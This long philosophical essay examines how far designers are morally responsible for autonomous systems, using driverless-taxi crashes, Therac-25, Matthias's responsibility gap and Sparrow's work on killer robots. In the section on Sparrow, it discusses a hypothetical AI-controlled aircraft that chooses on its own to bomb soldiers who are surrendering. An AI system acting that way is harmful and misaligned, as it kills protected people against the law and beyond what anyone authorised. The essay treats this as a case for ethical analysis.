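# The moral responsibility of designers for the decisions of the systems they build, and the standard that a replacement must do no more harm than what it replaces

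## What designers decide, and what it means to be responsible for it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step. People still choose beforehand how it will turn inputs into actions, and since at least the 1980s philosophers of computing have argued over how responsible those people are for the results. A related debate is whether systems that take over human work must do no more harm than the people they replace, and whether they must decide by standards at least as good as the ones those people had to meet. "Designer" here means anyone whose choices determine how a system decides, including engineers, managers and the company that releases the product.

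Suppose a taxi company replaces its drivers with driverless cars. One evening a man steps out from behind a parked van, and one of the cars brakes too late and breaks his leg. A year earlier, the police could have interviewed the driver. Now the only person in the car was a passenger looking at her phone.

The story is invented, but it closely resembles a real event. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo, an Alphabet company, struck a child who had run into the road from behind a tall SUV, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The child had minor injuries, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation.

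### Choices made before the journey

By the time the man stepped out, the company had already made most of the decisions that mattered. It had set the software's goal, which for a taxi means deciding how much weight to give to arriving soon, obeying the rules and not hitting anyone. It had chosen the recordings from which the software learned to recognise people and vehicles, and set safety margins, such as how certain the software must be before it brakes hard. It had also decided which roads the taxi could use, which tests were enough and when to release the software.

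Outsiders seldom see such choices in detail, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes them for the Uber test car that struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. This was a test car with a human operator aboard, so the report is no guide to how current robotaxis perform. Uber's engineers had confined the car to premapped routes, to 45 mph and to weather short of heavy rain or snow, but had put no limit on driving in the dark. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it treated anything labelled "other" as standing still. Whenever it changed a label, it dropped the record of where the object had been. The design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency,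 it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

That last fear was reasonable. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes workplace-injury records that the news site TechCrunch reviewed. One contractor supplying Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking, and an unexplained braking event kept one driver off work for more than 150 days. A brake that triggers easily protects the man behind the van but puts the passenger's neck at risk. Whoever sets the threshold is dividing risk between the two of them, whether or not anyone describes the decision that way.

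Designers choose what a machine-learning system does only indirectly. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such systems reach their goals without a complete set of explicit instructions. The taxi company's engineers chose the data, the objective and the pass mark, but the rule about men and vans came from training.

Discretion was shifting in this way before machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes how, when public offices automated tax returns, benefits and speeding tickets, the power to judge a case moved from the official at the counter to the managers and computer experts who turned policy into code. A speed camera, for example, can't let a driver off with a warning as a police officer can. The taxi company has likewise moved its drivers' discretion to people who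 will rarely see the streets where their decisions take effect.

### Process, action and outcome

Three things in the taxi story are easy to run together. The decision process is the way the system gets from its inputs to an action. The action is what the car physically does, and the outcome is what happens to people as a result. (To speak of a machine "deciding" need not imply a will. Porter and colleagues put a star on the word when they mean a machine's output, so that no reader takes it for a person's decision.)

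The Tempe record is precise enough to separate the process, the action and the outcome. The process began 5.6 seconds before impact, when radar detected the woman and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched among vehicle, other and bicycle. Each switch erased her tracking history, so the software kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane. At 1.2 seconds before impact the software finally placed her in the car's path, and the one-second suppression of braking began. The action was that the car, which was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected her, hit her at 39 mph. The outcome was her death.

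A bad process can also turn out to cause no harm. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The cars had driven past stopped buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for full deployment of its corrective software, and that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. If designers were responsible only for outcomes, they would have nothing to answer for here, which seems wrong.

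The Santa Monica collision may be the opposite case, a harmful outcome from a fairly good process. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact, and that its own model estimated a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even if the company's figures are right, they cover only the braking. The decision process also includes the approach speed. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, so one can still ask why the car was going 17 mph there.

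### Four ways of being responsible

Who was responsible for the broken leg depends on what "responsible" means. Most taxonomies of responsibility go back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and this report's usage is close to the one that Porter and colleagues built on his work.

Causal responsibility is the weakest sense of responsibility. They adopt a threshold test, on which something counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the event. The van, the man's step off the kerb and the braking threshold all pass this test, as do many other things. Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, and 82 of them happened while the Waymo was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). A stationary car can be part of the cause of a collision without anyone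 having done wrong by stopping it. Accident investigators rely on this distinction between cause and fault. The NTSB names a probable cause and contributing factors but, by regulation, does not assign blame.

Backward-looking moral responsibility means being properly blamed, or called on to answer, for something that has happened. A person can owe an answer without deserving blame. For example, the engineer who set the braking threshold may owe the injured man an explanation, but if she gives a good one, nobody should blame her.

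Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something goes well or to prevent a harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent, who is responsible for caring for a child whether or not anything has gone wrong. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, thought his profession neglected this kind of responsibility. In his example, a programmer had to write code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. The programmer solved the problem as given but never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height, and it crushed a patient to death. In Gotterbarn's view, the programmer had a duty to think about the patient from the start, and would have had that duty even if no patient had ever been in the way.

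Liability is a legal duty to pay or be penalised, and it can exist without moral fault. Negligence, the usual basis for a claim in common-law countries, does involve a kind of fault, because the injured man must show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused his injury, and that the injury fell within the duty's scope. Strict liability for defective products does not require a breach of that duty. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility in safety-critical AI, notes that vicarious liability can fall even on someone who made no causal contribution. If the company had kept its drivers, it would have had to pay for a driver's carelessness however well it had trained him. So the man with the broken leg may receive compensation even when no one deserves blame, and a court's order to pay does little to settle who is morally responsible.

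### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if they helped cause it, had control over what they did, and knew what they were doing or were at fault for not knowing. A human driver who hits the man easily meets the first condition. A designer contributes less directly, by setting a number months earlier, but a car with a different number might have stopped in time.

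The driver and the designer seem to differ most in the control they have. The driver has perhaps a second to react, and we excuse him if he had a seizure or if no human reflex could have been quick enough. The designer has no control in that second, but she had weeks beforehand to consult colleagues and run simulations, and she could have made the car creep past parked vans. In one way that is more control than any driver has. But it is control over a policy for thousands of encounters, and whether that amounts to control over this one is debatable. Van de Poel and Sand, two philosophers of technology, observe that people commonly assume nobody can be responsible for what is beyond their control. The two philosophers then ask what kind of control each kind of responsibility requires. A designer's control also depends on rank, since a junior engineer whose manager dictated the threshold may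 have had little practical choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. Philosophers disagree about how specific John's foresight must be. Some require a belief that an event of exactly this kind might follow, while for others it is enough that he thought someone might get hurt. The driver in the taxi story meets the condition on either reading, since everyone who drives in a city has been warned about people stepping out from behind vans. The choice matters more for the designer. If the condition requires a very specific belief, she will often not meet it, because she never imagined this manoeuvre on this sort of street. If a general belief is enough, every car designer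 meets it, since they all know that somebody will eventually be hit, and the condition no longer distinguishes one designer from another.

Ignorance excuses people only when they are not to blame for being ignorant. Alvarez and Littlejohn note in *When Ignorance is No Excuse* that there is little disagreement about this when the ignorance concerns facts. If you had no idea there was arsenic in the sugar, you are not to blame for poisoning someone's tea. But if John thought a button was a light switch because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, his ignorance is his own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this kind of act a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant of the wrong he is about to do. A driver's benighting act might be setting off with a fogged windscreen. A designer's might be skipping the night-time tests, or never checking whether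 the training data contained anyone crossing between junctions.

Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, hold that John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. Their view implies that a great many careless people are blameless. Their opponents reply that hardly anyone would excuse a babysitter for forgetting an infant's allergy. The dispute is unresolved, but it may matter less for companies than for drivers, because a decision to skip a test, unlike a lapse of attention, tends to leave a trail of emails.

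Porter and colleagues argue that a person deserves blame only if they have also fallen short of a duty, or of the care that others can expect. Law and custom have largely settled what care drivers owe, but it is much less clear what designers owe. Much of the interest in the two standards for replacement systems comes from the hope that they could define it.

### Whether the car itself could be to blame

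Most philosophers deny that present machines can be blamed. Porter and colleagues argue that this is because an AI system cannot choose to refrain from acting as it does. Other writers cite its lack of sentience, or the pointlessness of punishing something that cannot suffer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing describes several views held by the minority who disagree. Daniel Dennett thought in 1997 that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible, and that such a computer was a real possibility. John Sullins wrote in 2006 that even the modest robots of the day were moral agents "of a sort". Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders proposed in 2004 to call some artificial agents accountable without calling them responsible, much as we correct a dog. Floridi later extended responsibility itself to artificial agents that are autonomous,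 interactive and able to learn. Deborah Johnson objected that treating the artefact as the agent draws attention away from the people who made and deployed it. Her objection is persuasive in the taxi case, because although modifying or scrapping the car might prevent the next injury, the car cannot explain the braking threshold to the injured man or apologise for it. If the majority is right, either some person is responsible for the broken leg or there is a responsibility gap, in which blame seems fitting but no person meets the conditions for it.

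### Three claims

The position under examination consists of three claims:

- Designers are responsible for the decision processes they build.
- A system that replaces people or an older technology must cause no more harm than what it replaces (the no-more-harm standard).
- A system that does a person's job must meet the standards of decision-making set for that person (the human-parity standard).

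An argument for one of these claims need not support the others, though they are often made together. Someone can hold the taxi company answerable for its braking threshold and still think the right test is whether it made the car as safe as it reasonably could, which doesn't involve comparing the car with a human driver.

A city official could require, as a condition of the company's licence and purely for public safety, that its cars injure people no more often than the old drivers did. She would not need to decide who deserves blame or care how the software reaches its decisions, so long as fewer people get hurt. Waymo's record suggests that a fleet could meet this condition without matching human drivers in every respect. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as finding roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in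 2025, though experts have cautioned in the Los Angeles Times that the available data reflect limited operating conditions. If the figure holds up, the fleet crashes less often than people do but breaks a rule about school buses that human drivers have to obey.

A person can also accept the human-parity standard on its own. If the company's old drivers were far better than the law required, a fleet that drove as well as a careful and competent driver, the legal benchmark, would meet the standard and still injure more people than they had. A person might also insist on that standard for anything that drives a taxi while doubting, because of the worries about control, that the designers are to blame when a car falls below it.

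## How responsibility for a system's behaviour is traced to its design

If designers are responsible for the decision processes they build, it must be possible to trace the man's broken leg to choices made by people who were nowhere near the street. Designers select an objective, training data, constraints, tests and limits on use. The car applies all these choices at once, and a stranger ends up in hospital. How much the designers controlled, and how much they could have known, varies at each step.

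### From the objective to the injury

The company has more control over the objective than over anything else. If its engineers reward short journeys, and penalise collisions but not near misses, they can predict that the cars will pass parked vans faster than they otherwise would, though not which van will have a man behind it. They have less control over the data, because no set of recordings covers every street. But they can count what the recordings include, so not knowing about a gap is seldom a good excuse.

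Constraints are fixed limits that engineers place on learned behaviour, such as a top speed beside parked vehicles. An engineer who sets such a limit can work out much of its effect with school physics. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 5.7 metres to stop from 20 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph. Uber's engineers could have done a similar calculation for the one-second suppression of braking. At 44 mph, roughly the speed of the car in Tempe, a car covers nearly 20 metres in that second.

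Tests are how designers find out what they have built, so in choosing the tests they also choose what to remain ignorant of.

After release, the company still controls the limits on how its cars are used. It can pull them off a street at any time, and the fleet has been sending it records of near misses. If it leaves the cars where they are, it is making a new decision, with better information than it had at launch.

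The designers no longer have control when the man steps out, so anyone who traces responsibility back to them has to explain why the control they exercised months earlier is enough.

### Why the chain does not stop at the car

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues against ending the chain of responsibility at the car, even though the car did the braking. She starts from a standard philosophical account of action with five conditions: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; the agent's body moves; the mental states cause the movement; the movement has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. A braking car arguably meets the last four. She argues that it fails the first because it has no mental states, and that even if we described its internal states as mental, it would have no intention that arises from freedom. Some of her opponents reply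 that neural networks can be non-deterministic, as people seem to be. She answers that we have no way of knowing whether the two kinds of indeterminacy are alike in the way that matters morally.

She calls the car a moral entity, unlike a falling branch, which is morally neutral and could not have been otherwise. People made the car to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and they could have made it respond differently. She holds that whenever a computer system acts, the intentions of its designer and its user are at work, along with the dispositions built into it.

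Johnson's simplest case is a landmine that kills a child years after the battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill the child. But nobody can explain why the mine was there, or why a child's weight set it off, without mentioning what they intended. Johnson then considers a program that learns better ways of planting worms in other people's computers. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but in her view that means only that they were doing something risky. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues similarly that when the machines in an automated car factory adapt to their inputs, they are executing a program that provided for adaptation from the beginning. Systems that surprise their makers remain a harder case, because a designer can provide for adaptation without foreseeing each result.

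Designers can be responsible even if the car counts as some kind of agent. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) describes an earlier position, developed by Johnson with Thomas Powers, that treats even a speed bump as a moral agent. A pothole also slows cars, but a speed bump does so because somebody intended it to. Powers and Johnson nevertheless placed responsibility for the speed bump's effects with the people who gave it that purpose, most prominently its designers. Brey objects that calling artefacts agents obscures important differences between them and people, and prefers to call them moral factors. This disagreement over how to classify the speed bump does not change its designer's responsibility.

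Johnson's argument shows that designers belong in the moral assessment of an injury, but it doesn't show that they are to blame. When a car hits a guard rail and the driver survives, the rail's designers are as involved as the landmine's designers were when it injured someone in the field. Blaming designers also requires a standard of conduct to judge them by.

### Foreseeable effects and due care

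In 2010 the computer scientist Keith Miller began a collective effort to write principles of responsibility for computing artefacts, which became known as "The Rules". Over 50 people from nine countries had signed them by the time of Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (2012). Under the first rule, the people who design, develop or deploy an artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share that responsibility with others who do the same or who knowingly use the artefact. Under a second rule, no one's responsibility shrinks just because more people become involved.

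The first rule covers the artefact itself and its foreseeable effects. On a natural reading, the taxi company is responsible for its braking threshold whether or not anyone has been hurt. It is also responsible for the broken leg, because a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is easy to foresee on a city street. It would probably not be responsible for a burglary by someone who climbed onto a parked taxi to reach a window.

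The fourth rule requires designers to make a reasonable effort to take account of the "sociotechnical system" around the artefact, meaning the people, customs, laws and infrastructure among which it works. Without this rule, designers might limit what they could foresee by not looking very far. For example, if an engineer tested her braking software only on an empty track and it later failed to brake for a van, she couldn't use the lack of vans on the track as an excuse.

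The Rules leave open how careful designers must be. The philosopher Kenneth Alpern had addressed that question in a 1983 essay on the moral responsibility of engineers. He began with a principle of ordinary morality, that people should take due care not to contribute to significant harm to others. In his view, due care includes finding out what harm one's actions may do, taking precautions, and being ready to make sacrifices to reduce the risk. A corollary is that people who could contribute to greater harm, or play a more critical part in causing it, owe more care than others. Engineers therefore owe more care than most people for the same reason that a bus driver owes more than a cyclist, and no special code is needed to explain why so much is expected of them.

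An engineer who sets a braking threshold for a whole fleet may deny responsibility for the harm it causes because her managers decide what the company releases. Alpern argued that engineers can have control without the power to make the final decision. A dangerous product harms people partly because engineers drew up and submitted its design, and the harm could not have happened if they had refused to do so when they had good reason to think it dangerous.

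That is true of the engineers as a group, but if a single engineer refuses, a colleague may be doing her work the next day. Alpern recognised that engineers can suffer for refusing, and pointed to ways society could support them, including regulation, legal remedies and professional bodies willing to use censure, boycotts and strikes.

### Robots as products

A group of British academics and industry figures arrived at a similar view for more practical reasons. They met in September 2010 at a retreat held by two research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and drafted five principles, which went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published them formally. The group took the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a point of departure and rejected them, partly because Asimov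 addressed his laws to robots, when any real law has to address the people who design and use them. The five principles are, in substance:

- Robots are multi-use tools, and nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
- Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots, as far as is practicable, to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
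- Robots are products, and designers should use processes that assure their safety and security.
- Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

In their commentary on the second principle, Boden and colleagues maintain that if a robot's actions break the law, the legal and moral responsibility always lies with one or more human beings. Users and owners carry some of it. For example, a parent who buys a robot toy may have to supervise the child who plays with it. The group meant the principles to inform debate, not as hard-and-fast laws.

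In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who helped draft the principles, says they were motivated by the worry that people identify with robots so readily that companies and governments could set robots up as the responsible parties. She sums up her position as "Authorship yields responsibility", and holds that a robot's manufacturer should have exactly as much responsibility for its working to specification as the manufacturer of a car or a power tool.

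*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how we usually hold the operator of an unintelligent machine responsible for what it does, and sometimes hold the manufacturer responsible instead when the machine departs from its specification. This practice suits a power tool better than a driverless taxi, which may have no operator. If a taxi without an operator brakes late, as its specification allows, there is no one to hold responsible under the usual practice. It still seems fair to ask the person or company that wrote the specification to answer for what it permits.

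*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* is more pessimistic about autonomous AI agents, arguing that looking for a responsible owner may be futile when they operate at scale in the economy. The taxi case is easier because the company's name is on the door. For robots without such a name, Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the one Britain keeps for cars.

### A reflex and a policy

All of these arguments concern what designers did before the accident, which affects what they are responsible for. Suppose a dog runs into the road, and a human driver swerves and hits a cyclist. He had no time to weigh the dog against the cyclist. Johnson observes that moral responsibility makes no sense for involuntary behaviour such as a reflex or a sneeze, and a panicked swerve is close to a reflex.

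Now suppose a driverless taxi makes the same swerve. Its designers had settled months earlier what the car would do when something entered the lane, either by writing a rule or by what they rewarded in training. They can't offer the driver's excuse that there was no time to think, though they may have chosen well and the cyclist may have been unlucky.

The driver also swerved only once, whereas the designers' rule will produce a similar swerve in every car that meets a similar dog. Assessing the rule therefore means looking at everything it does across the fleet. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, show how a designer can go wrong by considering cases one at a time. In their example, a self-driving ambulance uses its siren and lights in emergencies, but the designer has added instructions to use them for some non-emergency patients too. Each instruction covers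 only one pair of locations, one hour of the morning and one route, so it applies too rarely for other drivers to notice. But the real reason behind all of them is to move patients faster, and if every ambulance acted on that reason, drivers would start to ignore sirens and the patients would gain nothing.

Hooker and Kim apply a principle derived from Kant, that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. For an individual, the test is usually a thought experiment, because most other people will go on doing as they please, but it comes close to predicting what a fleet running the same software will do. When a neural network selects the action, the designer has to investigate what would happen if all ambulances followed the network, and Hooker and Kim concede that this could be difficult because the network is opaque. They apply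 the test to the human designer as long as the machine can't form and examine reasons of its own.

### Two firms and one injury

Imagine two taxi companies that release the same driving software after skipping the same night-time tests. A car from the first company fails to recognise a pedestrian in the dark and hits her. By chance, the second company's cars never encounter a pedestrian in that situation before an update fixes the fault. Is the first company more to blame than the second?

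Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck, a term that comes from work by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel in the 1970s. One of Nagel's examples is a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. He will blame himself if a child runs into the road and is killed because he can't stop, but he will have little to reproach himself with if no child appears, although he was just as negligent.

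If people are to blame only for what they control, the two companies are equally to blame, since neither controlled whether a pedestrian turned up. Yet only the first injured someone, and only it owes that person an explanation, an apology and compensation. Both judgments can be right if fault depends on the process, which was the same in both companies, and obligations to the victim depend on the outcome. Some philosophers would say that causing an injury in itself also makes the first company more blameworthy, but the general problem is still open.

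Looking at the development process helps most when many people contributed to one harm. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing and exaggerated claims about its reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing notes that the negligence of those involved might not have been fatal without the other contributing events. Inadequate testing was a failure of care whatever the others did, whereas judging only by outcomes would let each person point out that the deaths had depended on somebody else.

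Luck also matters less as a fleet grows. If injuries are independent, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year with a habit that injures someone once per million miles on average has about a two-in-three chance of driving for 40 years without hurting anyone. A fleet with an equally dangerous flaw that covers a million miles a week has only about a 2 percent chance of going four weeks without an injury. So a company with this flaw and a clean record probably either has a small fleet or found the flaw quickly.

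### When other people intervene

Other people act after a system is designed and before it injures someone. Someone parked the van where it blocked the view, and the man chose to step out from behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people also use technology in ways its designers did not foresee. One might conclude that whoever acted last is responsible.

When someone's action comes between a design and an injury, the designers' responsibility depends partly on whether they should have expected that action. If a man steps in front of a car, his step does not relieve the designers of its braking software, because stopping for people who step out is part of what the software is for. Sometimes the design helps cause the action. One operator of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of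 which did not involve patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. The people who designed those messages had made her lapse likely.

Designers have a better defence when a user alters the machine or puts it to an outlandish use. Grodzinsky and colleagues think that developers need to be able to trust users not to do this, and that a user with a new purpose for the machine should consult its makers first. If someone bought one of the taxis second-hand and taped over a sensor, he would bear most of the blame for a resulting collision.

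In some intermediate cases, users trusted a system too much. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly but did not dispute the Vincennes crew's identification, because their captains believed that the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis defence system provided information they lacked. It is debatable whether the designers of Aegis should have foreseen that the crews of other ships would defer to it.

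### Incentives in place of responsibility

A more radical objection is that there is no need to find out who is responsible. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018), an earlier version of the paper with the ambulance, calls the problem of responsibility for intelligent machines "a nonproblem". Hooker argues from determinism. Physical and social causes determine what everyone does, so it is difficult to call anyone responsible in more than the weakest sense. In his view, the need we feel to hold people responsible is really a need to encourage ethical behaviour, and determinism helps with that because we can change behaviour through its causes.

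On this view, society should look for the rules that produce the best results. Hooker suggests that it may sometimes help to make designers legally liable even when they have taken every available precaution. He finds a precedent in the American doctrine of strict product liability. Manufacturers who bear the cost of defects build it into the price, which may lead producers and buyers to make more rational decisions. The proposal appears in the version Hooker wrote alone, but not in the one he published with Tae Wan Kim in 2019. In a book chapter of the same year, *Ethical Implications of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Business and Society*, Hooker and Kim ask whether existing concepts of responsibility and liability are adequate when companies use autonomous robots as scapegoats.

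One reply is that if determinism abolishes responsibility at all, it also abolishes it for human drivers, so it gives no reason to excuse designers in particular. Another is that an incentive has to be applied to someone. Making the manufacturer pay is useful because the manufacturer can change the design and is well placed to learn its risks, whereas fining the passenger would do nothing to protect the next pedestrian. To choose sensibly whom to penalise, Hooker would have to ask who controlled what and who could have known the risks, and he hoped to avoid those questions.

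Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) suggests combining the two approaches by treating responsibility as a set of practices that people can design. It recommends addressing responsibility early in a technology's development, and gives the example of designers who build in recorders so that investigators can trace the events behind an accident and decide who is accountable. Holding an engineer responsible is itself an incentive, because she has a reason to choose her braking threshold carefully if she expects to have to explain it. It also gives the injured man an explanation, which a payment might not, since a well-insured company could compensate him within a week without ever finding out why its car braked so late.

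## When the system does something its designers did not foresee

Suppose the taxi company does investigate, and finds that the car braked late because its software had learned, after thousands of uneventful trips in service, to treat a certain kind of parked van as a sign that the street ahead was clear. The engineers built the software that learned this rule, but they neither chose nor predicted it, and nobody at the company knew about it until the man was in hospital.

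### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, gave the best-known argument that nobody is to blame in cases like this. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual division of responsibility between a machine's operator and its manufacturer. He thought this division worked only while somebody could specify in advance what the machine would do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

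1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. When a machine goes on learning in use, its makers and operators cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they do not have enough control over it.
3. Nobody else has enough control over it either.
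4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things such machines do.

Most of the paper defends the second premise. A programmer who writes every instruction can read the program and find her mistakes. The designer of a neural network can only test it, because what the network has learned is spread across a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. In reinforcement learning, the designer even has to permit mistakes, because the system learns from rewards by trial and error.

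One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it can't predict who will wait in the meantime. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

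Matthias did not think society could realistically give up such machines, so he concluded that morality and law had to find a way to deal with the gap. He mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, which weakens his case. Liability can exist without fault, so his argument, if it works, applies only to blame.

### Sparrow's killer robots

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for doing so, and perhaps has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try instead.

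Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are to blame. Blaming them would be fair if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

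Sparrow argues that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commanding officer for its choices. The officer seems a better candidate for blame because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, but those shells don't choose where to land.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that it can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. If we punished the machine and then found that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. A machine that met these conditions would count as one of our own soldiers, so sending it to war would no longer spare us any deaths.

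Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, partly because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. So he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, even if they would discriminate better than soldiers do, as some people claim. He exempts the weapons that existed in 2007, which he regards as similar to other long-range weapons.

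Sparrow's argument depends less on prediction than Matthias's does. He points out that a child assassin might be a more reliable way of killing a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. He thinks it is hard to say who is responsible because the child can act on his own decisions but is not mature enough to answer for them. He expects intelligent weapons to be in the same position.

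Neither of Sparrow's comparisons is entirely convincing. Parents stop being responsible for their grown children largely because the children become responsible for themselves, and he denies that the machine becomes responsible for itself. He also writes that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians. Most people would surely blame the adults who armed the children, and blame them more because the children could not understand what they were doing.

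### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a risk

Matthias's second premise is plausible for a machine that keeps learning in use. It is less plausible if the company freezes the software before release, because engineers can then test the version that will be on the road, though tests never cover everything.

The first premise is harder to assess, because "control" could mean control over a particular act or control over a risk. Suppose one lift ride in 100,000 strands a passenger for half an hour, and the tower's lifts make 10,000 rides a day. The manufacturer can't predict who will be stranded, but it can expect about one such passenger every ten days, and it can decide before selling the lifts whether that is acceptable.

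Matthias mentions statistical predictions in a footnote, and dismisses them because they do not guarantee that the machine will make no errors. But blame does not require that kind of certainty. We blame a man who fires a rifle into a crowded park with his eyes shut, even though he doesn't know whether he will hit anyone.

Releasing a system can therefore be reckless, if the designers know it poses a serious risk and have no good reason to take that risk. It can also be negligent, if reasonable care would have revealed the risk to them. Sparrow makes an exception for negligent programmers, and Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Both treat negligence as a side issue, but it is probably the main issue for a taxi company. Although its engineers could not have predicted what the car would learn about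 vans, they could have predicted that a car that learns in traffic will sometimes learn something false, and they could have tested each change before the car acted on it. Similarly, the makers of the robot dog could have limited its speed indoors.

Suppose that the taxi company did test every change, that the remaining risk was small and worth taking, and that the man broke his leg anyway. Then nobody is to blame. It isn't clear that this is a responsibility gap, because it isn't clear that anyone should be blamed. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a Mars rover in a hole during a sandstorm, while steering it by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. An accident with a learning machine may feel different because the machine seems to have decided something, but that doesn't show that anyone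 did wrong.

### Four gaps and the replies to them

Blame is only one of the things that can be missing when a machine surprises its makers. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

- Culpability: there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame for the harm.
- Moral accountability: the people involved cannot explain to those affected, or even to themselves, why the harm happened.
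- Public accountability: public bodies cannot explain to citizens the decisions they make with the system's help.
- Active responsibility: the people who build and use the system do not recognise their duties to prevent harm, or are in no position to carry them out.

Matthias was writing about culpability. If somebody took an unjustified risk in releasing a system, they can be blamed for recklessness or negligence, so there is no culpability gap. The other gaps can remain, because a plainly negligent company may still be unable to tell the injured man what its network had learned.

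The philosopher Sven Nyholm doubts that machines act independently enough to create a culpability gap. He thinks robots such as driverless cars act in collaboration with people who set their goals, watch over them and can stop or change them. In his view, these people are responsible roughly as a supervisor is responsible for a subordinate's work. This view fits the taxi company, which chose the goals and can recall the cars. It also helps with active responsibility, because it implies that the company has a duty to supervise the cars.

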